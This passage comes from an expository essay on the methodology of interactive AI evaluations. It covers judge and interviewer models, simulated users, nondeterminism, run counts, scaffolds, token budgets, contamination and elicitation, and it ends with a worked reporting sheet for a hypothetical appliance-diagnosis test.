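The coefficient is only 0.52, even though the four models finished in the same order both times, because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. GPT-5-mini led Grok-4.1-fast by less than one point with the first judge and by nearly 11 with the second. With the second judge, the other three models were spaced only 0.44 points apart. Yue and colleagues published two sets of scores with Qwen-VL-Max as judge that differ by 0.1 to 1.3 points for the same model, so the order of those three could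 easily be due to chance.

The theory can also be used to estimate how many judges a tester would need. Averaging over judges divides both kinds of error by the number of judges. With four judges, the coefficient for relative standing would rise to 0.81, which is good enough for many purposes. The coefficient for absolute level would be only 0.14, and raising it to 0.80 would take about a hundred judges. Using one named judge for all models, and never comparing the scores with those from a different judge, takes far less work.

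These figures illustrate the method but are not good estimates. Two judges are far too few to show how much judges vary in general. This pair also exaggerates the spread, because the third judge's scores lay between theirs. Four models are few as well, and removing one of them, GPT-5-mini, lowers the coefficient for relative standing from 0.52 to 0.37.

Adding more judges would not explain the drop in scores, because the replacement changed the description of the page, the answers to the questions and the marking all at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have given worse help, or it may have given equally good help and marked more harshly. To separate the two, researchers could have each judge mark the pages that players built with the other judge's help. If Qwen-VL-Max gave high marks to pages built with Gemini's help, the drop would be mostly due to marking, and a simple correction to the scale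 might fix it. If the marks stayed low, the help itself would be worse, and no correction could recover what the players might have built with better answers.

### Models that interview other models

Some interactive benchmarks use a language model as the tester. In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) start with a question from an ordinary benchmark, then have an interviewer model ask follow-up questions about the same knowledge. They wanted to expose models that had seen the benchmark's answers in training. Such training raises benchmark scores, but they found that it did not help models in the conversation and sometimes made them perform worse.

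KIEval's follow-up questions work like transfer problems. KIEval also assigns interviewing and marking to separate roles, so researchers can replace one and keep the other. The web page task did not separate them.

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to dynamic assessment. The interviewer first rewrites a benchmark question to make a memorised answer less useful, then gives feedback on the model's answer and asks further questions. The results separate the quality of the first answer from how well the model responds to feedback, much as Poehner and Lantolf's language tests gave an "actual" and a "mediated" score.

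Both methods leave the wording of the questions and feedback to the interviewer. Even with the same interviewer and instructions, two models can face interviews of different difficulty because their first answers lead the conversation in different directions. The interviewer's ability also affects the results, as Rontogiannis and colleagues found when they changed interviewers in their programming test. It is therefore best to compare results from the same version of the same interviewer, and testers should save the full conversations so that others can check whether some models got easier questions.

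### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, the tested model works as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. The simulated customer has instructions to make a request, such as exchanging an item, and reveals the details during the conversation. A program then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The marking is therefore fixed, but the tested model's chances of success still depend on how clearly the simulated customer explains the request.

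Real customers may explain themselves differently from simulated ones. The Swiss experiment with figure puzzles showed that a person and a program can have different effects even when they convey the same content. Researchers can test simulated users for this difference directly by giving the same tasks to real people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shopping tasks from τ-bench. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The agent did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones.

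Errors in opposite directions are harder to correct than a constant one. If simulated customers always lowered success by five points, a tester could add five points to every score, but here the correction depends on the difficulty of the task. It may also depend on the agent, since one agent may ask a confused customer to clarify while another guesses. The study also found that simulated customers represented some groups of people worse than others, including speakers of Indian English. A company that chose an agent by its average score with simulated customers could end up serving some of its real customers badly.

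A tester could use simulated users for the thousands of conversations that would be too expensive to run with people, and have real people repeat a random sample of the same tasks with each agent. The participants should include the kinds of people who will use the system. If the agents rank differently with people than with the simulation, the tester should trust the results with people and use the simulated scores only to find faults.

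## Repeating a result across runs, dates and laboratories

A fixed list of questions is fairly easy to repeat. Anyone with the list, the scoring rule and the model can ask the questions again, and a mistake on the third question doesn't affect the fourth. In an interactive test, each reply affects what comes next, so a small early difference can make two runs diverge.

Suppose a model has to find out why a lamp won't light. It may ask up to three yes-or-no questions before naming the fault, which is a defective new bulb. In one run, it first asks whether the bulb works in another lamp. The answer is no, and it blames the bulb. In another run, it first asks whether the bulb is new. The answer is yes, so it rules out the bulb, asks about the fuse and the cable, and finally blames the switch.

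Both opening questions are sensible, and the model may pick either by chance, but from then on the two runs are different tests. If two runs have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to match at each exchange, about 12 per cent of pairs will still match after 20 exchanges. Runs of two different models will usually diverge sooner than two runs of the same model. This is only partly a flaw, because asking good questions is part of what the test measures, but a single run can't show whether a model usually asks them.

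### Randomness at temperature zero

Testers can try to remove chance from a model's choices by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The same input should then always produce the same output, but often it doesn't because computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each step. If it keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 1,001. The chips that run language models do huge numbers of additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they process together. A tester who uses a company's servers can't control this. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can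 change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of its answer then follows from a different text.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that at temperature zero, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Nine per cent is about three of the 30 problems. Reasoning models' outputs diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

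Calculating with more digits largely removes the problem but takes more memory and time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, instead wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The software slows the main calculations by about 20 per cent, and results can still differ between types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation* describes another method that gives identical results on different types of chip. A laboratory can use these methods only with models it runs itself, so they are more useful for keeping the tester's behaviour constant than for testing a company's latest model.

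### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance matters in long tasks. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 software repairs in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

One pair of attempts resembles the lamp example. At temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B twice produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a repair to Django, a tool for building websites. Then the wording differed slightly. In one attempt the model searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and made the repair correctly.

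Over 500 tasks, most accidents of this kind cancel out. Even so, the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. Temperature zero did not reduce it. The number of runs each system needs, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, is roughly:

runs per system = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

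With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes nine runs of each system to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most published scores in this field come from a single run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck.

Short tests need even more runs. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 puzzles, the standard deviation of its score is about 11 points, and detecting a ten-point difference takes 20 runs of each model. The formula assumes that one run doesn't affect another, so if hints stay in the context, the tester should count whole sessions, not puzzles, as separate observations.

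More runs make the result for these puzzles more precise, but they don't show how the model would do on different puzzles, which is a separate source of uncertainty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use statistical models that separate such sources and estimate the difficulty of each question. The report illustrates the approach with 22 AI models on three static benchmarks. An interactive version would also need a term for the tester.

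An average can also hide how much a model's results vary between attempts. DeepSWE solved an average of 34.4 per cent of the repairs per attempt, but it solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts and only 15.5 per cent in all five. The 52.9 per cent figure matters to someone who can check answers and try again, and the 15.5 per cent figure to someone who relies on every attempt.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that forcing a model to give the same output every time is the wrong goal, because it hides this variation. The DeepSWE results are good evidence for that view. With one of the scaffolds, the model solved 31.4 per cent of the repairs at the temperature its developers recommend and 20.4 per cent at temperature zero. A tester who chose zero to make the result easier to repeat would have measured a noticeably worse system than the one people use.

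### Reasoning effort and interaction budget

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write before answering. More effort usually improves results, but the gain depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, it made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's results once the scaffold preserved the model's earlier reasoning. The gain can be much larger in advanced mathematics.

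The interaction budget can have a larger effect than any of the chance differences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that, for the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would show what a strong model can do.

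The token limit also distorts comparisons over time, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. With 50 million tokens, progress over the past year looked about 60 per cent faster than with 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI originally chose the lower limit to keep its results comparable. UK AISI also found that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit standardised the procedure, but the scores partly measured how efficiently each model worked. UK AISI now recommends plotting success against budget, which shows whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. Testing at several budgets is expensive, so a tester who can test at only one should at least report how many runs reached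 the limit.

Tests that offer help set several limits at once, such as how many questions a model can ask and how many tokens it can use. A model that can ask only three questions has to choose them carefully even if its tokens are unlimited, and one with few tokens has to answer quickly however many questions it is allowed. Reasoning effort interacts with both limits, since a model that thinks for longer may run out of tokens before it has used its last hint.

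### Scaffolds, interfaces and guidance

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 hospital office tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. The models worked on simulated websites, and a task counted as complete only if every step was right. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks with the researchers' own scaffold and screenshots alone. It completed 36.3 per cent with Anthropic's computer-use tool, again from screenshots alone, and 51.9 per cent with the researchers' scaffold and a labelled list of the buttons and fields on each page.

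In all three cases the model received the same general guidance about how to use the websites. This guidance also made a large difference. Without it, Opus using the labelled list completed about 26 per cent of a smaller set of 35 tasks, roughly half its rate on the full set with guidance. The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Bedi and colleagues found that guidance helped consistently.

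Some of it resembles a hint in dynamic assessment, such as the advice to collect every document before leaving the patient's record. Other parts only explain the controls, for example that one command for choosing from a menu does not work on these sites.

The scaffold also changed which model scored higher. On the researchers' scaffold with screenshots, Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 9.6 points. When GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own tool, it beat Kimi by 11.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the repairs with a minimal scaffold and 34.9 per cent with a more elaborate one. Its lead over DeepSWE was 32 points with the minimal scaffold and half a point with the elaborate one, which DeepSWE's developers had used in training.

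Scores can vary even within a single scaffold. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the basic software the same and changed only how the work was divided among copies of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 76.7 on command-line tasks when it worked as one agent and 67.5 with the worst division of work, but on everyday office tasks the best division raised its score from 53.6 to 71.8. No arrangement was best for everything, so a laboratory can't make its results fair just by choosing a "neutral" scaffold.

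### Updated and retired models

A result may also change because a company has updated the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 during 2023. Testers can record version names, but a name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Different companies can offer the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a shorter context or with weights rounded to save memory (quantisation).

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that faulty settings and changes on a provider's side may be hard to see in an average score. The Network, which brings together government institutes from ten members including Britain, Japan and the United States, advises evaluators to run a small trial, compare its scores with those the developer published, and investigate large discrepancies. This check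 is useful, but an evaluator who investigates only disappointing scores will miss errors that made results look better.

The tester can also change or become unavailable. In HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 marks 521 of the 1,698 steps. If OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the original test. Before a tester model becomes unavailable, the laboratory should use both it and its replacement to test the same set of models. If all the scores shift by about the same amount, the laboratory can correct for the difference. Otherwise, it has to start a new series.

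### When hints enter the training data

A developer may train a new model on text that includes the questions from an old test. This risk is greater for interactive tests than for static ones. In a static test, the company that runs the model receives only the questions, but in a test with graduated prompts it may also receive every hint and finally the worked solution. Even if the tester publishes nothing, the company may keep the conversations unless an agreement prevents it.

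Bedi and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a model can learn from such records. They recorded runs on 100 of their tasks, with step-by-step instructions for each, and trained the model Qwen 3.5 on the records. It then completed 40 per cent of the remaining 35 tasks without such instructions, 23 percentage points more than before training. The experiment was legitimate because the 35 tasks were new, and the model had evidently learned something useful about the websites. But a developer who trained a model on records of the test itself could get a large increase that would be weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

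It is hard to tell from the scores whether a model has already seen the puzzles and their hints, because a model that remembers the hints needs fewer of them, as a better learner would. Testers can check by writing new puzzles with the same rules. If a new version of a model needs far fewer hints than the old version on the old puzzles but not on the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones before.

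Keeping the test secret is the simplest protection. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme, starting with image analysis, that tests models on hidden data in a sealed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). If a test included hints, the tester would also have to work inside the sealed environment, and outside researchers would have less chance to notice a badly written hint.

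### Elicitation and unequal effort

Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions, changing settings or adding tools. Too little elicitation can make a capable model look weak. This is a serious error in safety testing, where the purpose is to find out whether a model could do something dangerous.

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published guidelines recommending that evaluators begin with basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures and treat them differently depending on how easily more work could fix them (METR, 2024). This lets evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work without doing all of that work. METR also thought that active elicitation would make tests harder to game.

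This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating one model, but it is less suitable for comparing two. An evaluator who knows a model well may recognise a failure as a formatting problem, but attribute a similar failure in an unfamiliar model to lack of ability. Feuerstein's examiners could also decide that a failure didn't count.

Unequal effort also creates score differences by chance. Suppose a team tries 30 equally good prompts on its own model and only one on a competitor's. If each prompt's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the 30 will score about six points above average. The Network therefore wants evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of puzzles and compute the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests two to five puzzles for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the collection for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final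 test.

That removes the false six points but makes the final score less precise. Of 100 puzzles, perhaps 22 would be left for the final test, and a score of 50 per cent on 22 puzzles has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the size of the tuning set matters more than its share. For a short interactive test, a smaller tuning set and a larger final set would usually be better.

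A separate final test doesn't correct for unequal effort, because a team that tries 30 prompts may find one that really is better. Testers could give each model the same number of hours or prompts, or continue until it stops improving. The last option comes closest to measuring what each model can do, but someone has to decide when to stop. The Network advises marking every model's work by the same rules, while how far the prompts may differ should depend on the purpose of the test. The question of how far they may differ resembles the dispute over whether equal treatment of learners is fair.

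In dynamic assessment, elicitation is easy to confuse with help. A practical rule is to count instructions as elicitation if every copy of the model gets them before it starts, and as help if they come after a failure or go only to some copies. The tester should report both, because otherwise a laboratory could move its best hint into the opening instructions and report that the model needed no help.

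### How developers and outside evaluators report results

Developers usually want to show what a model can do with the software they built for it, as with OpenAI's settings for ARC-AGI-3. Outside evaluators often want common conditions, such as UK AISI's old token limit. A developer's score is better evidence of what the developer's customers might get with the same settings. It is poor evidence that the model is better than a competitor's, because the competitor's score may come from a less suitable scaffold or a smaller budget.

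Testing models under the same conditions doesn't guarantee a realistic result either. UK AISI found that scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. So a developer's report and an outside evaluator's report can't replace each other, and a chart that combines results from both calls for particular care.

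Government institutes have tried to develop common methods through joint exercises. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, a second exercise in February 2025 compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages.

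The third tested models as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand on fraud and leaks of private information. Two models worked on tasks in nine languages, two other models judged their behaviour, and people checked the judgements. In some of the original benchmarks, a language model had simulated the agents' tools, such as an email program. This was flexible, but the tools could respond differently from run to run, so the organisers wrote fixed versions by hand. They accepted that this made the test less realistic because it let them repeat the test across languages.

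Singapore ran the tests for this strand, and participants in other countries analysed the results in their own languages. France and South Korea also tried variations. The exercise could show whether people and judge models agreed about a recorded conversation, but not whether nine institutes would get the same score if each ran the test independently. Seah and colleagues say they were more interested in methods than in results. A separate cybersecurity strand came closer to checking reproducibility, because three members ran tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

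A stricter exercise could copy chemical laboratories that each analyse samples from the same bottle. Each institute would receive the same frozen model, tester, puzzles and software, run the test separately, and then repeat it with its own scaffold. If the scores agreed in the first round and differed in the second, the scaffolds would be the likely cause of the difference.

### Remedies and their costs

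A frozen open-weight model makes a good tester because nobody can update or withdraw it. The laboratory also has to keep the same software, settings and preferably type of chip, or the tester may behave differently. The main drawback is that a tester from 2026 may fail to follow the reasoning of a much stronger model from 2028. Developers can also run the tester as often as they like to learn which answers it accepts.

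Hints from a fixed list avoid changes in the tester, but they will fit some mistakes badly. A useful compromise is to let a frozen model choose from a written list. The model may still choose the wrong hint, but other people can inspect every possible hint, and the tester can't reveal anything that isn't on the list. Using several testers shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them, as replacing the judge did in the web page task, but each additional tester requires another full set of conversations.

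Published transcripts let other researchers mark the answers again and look for hints that gave too much away. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, the test with simulated customers. Transcripts showed that the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which an overall success rate doesn't show. But transcripts also become training data, and they can't show how a model would have responded to a different hint. A laboratory can publish the transcripts for some puzzles, retire those puzzles, and let reviewers see the other transcripts in private.

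Saved states are the best answer to the branching problem. The tester saves the conversation and its environment at some point, then starts several copies from there. In the lamp example, a tester could save the run after the question about whether the bulb was new and see how often the model still recovers. The tester could also give two models the same unfinished conversation, so that both face the same test from there. But one model would then have to continue another's work, which may be harder than continuing its own.

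Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, used a version of this to test judge models. They replayed an agent's recorded actions to rebuild the files, databases or office documents it had left behind, then let the judge inspect them. For replay to work, they had to remove tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows or web searches whose answers would soon be out of date. Replay therefore favours predictable tasks, and a model that does well on them may still struggle with a website that changes while the model is using it.

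Shared software for running tests prevents many small differences between laboratories. The Network recommends packages such as Inspect and Moonshot. But a fault in a shared package will affect every laboratory in the same way, so their agreement may look more convincing than it is. An occasional test with independently written software would reveal such a fault.

Official guidance mostly improves how tests are described. NIST's draft voluntary guidelines, AI 800-2, published in January 2026, give advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Princeton researchers supported the draft but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own research. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, five runs of each system are enough to detect a difference of about 2.7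 points. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for a large benchmark, but too few for a test with 20 puzzles.

NIST also recommends that benchmark designers state what agents may and may not do, partly to prevent cheating. Otherwise, one laboratory might let a model search the internet for the answers while another forbids it. The Network's 2026 guidance builds on the NIST draft but leaves most questions about agents and scaffolds to other documents, so laboratories that run interactive tests still have to work out many details themselves.

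Another NIST draft, from August 2026, helps organisations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital may well learn more from its own test than from a general one, but its scores will be hard to compare with anybody else's. If it also wants comparable scores, it can add a few tasks from a shared test.

### A worked reporting sheet

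A hypothetical test shows what a laboratory would need to report. Models X and Y diagnose faults in simulated household appliances. A model reads a description, asks up to 12 yes-or-no questions and names the fault. After every wrong diagnosis, the laboratory saves the conversation and continues it in two copies. It gives the model a hint in one copy and tells it only that the diagnosis was wrong in the other. In both copies, the model can ask six more questions.

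| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether hints help each model, and whether they help one more than the other |
| Tested models | Exact version names and providers of X and Y; all runs between 9 and 13 November 2026 |
| Faults | 3 for exploration, 40 for tuning, 60 for the final test; written in October 2026 and never published |
| Tester | Open-weight model with saved weights and software, temperature zero, one type of chip; sees the list of facts about each appliance |
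| Help | One hint, which the tester chooses from a published list of 12; no hint names the faulty part |
| Scaffold | Full conversation stays in the context; no internet access or other tools |
| Elicitation | One working day and 12 versions of the instructions for each model, using only the tuning faults |
| Reasoning effort | Highest setting for both |
| Interaction budget | 18 questions and 40,000 tokens in total; 1 per cent of X's conversations and 7 per cent of Y's reached the token limit |
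| Runs | 10 per fault for each model, each starting in a new conversation |
| First diagnosis correct | X 52 per cent, Y 47 per cent |
| Correct after "wrong" message | X 61 per cent, Y 58 per cent |
| Correct after hint | X 74 per cent, Y 66 per cent |
| Effect of the hint itself | X 13 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 19), Y 8 points (3 to 13) |
| Difference between X and Y | 5 points (−3 to 13) |
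| Check with a second tester | Effect of the hint: X 11 points, Y 9 points |
| Problems | Tester gave a factually wrong reply in 6 of 200 conversations that two people checked |
| Access | Software, hint list and transcripts for 15 faults published, and those faults retired; reviewers may see the rest |

The hint helped both models, and the second tester got similar results. The laboratory can't say that X uses hints better, because the interval for the difference includes zero and Y ran out of tokens more often. If it had reported only the final scores of 74 and 66 per cent, readers would probably have concluded that X learned better.

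A second laboratory could use the sheet to repeat the test with the retired faults and check that its software behaves the same way. The laboratory could then write 60 faults of its own. If the hint again added about 13 points for X and eight for Y, the result would no longer depend on one laboratory's choice of faults.
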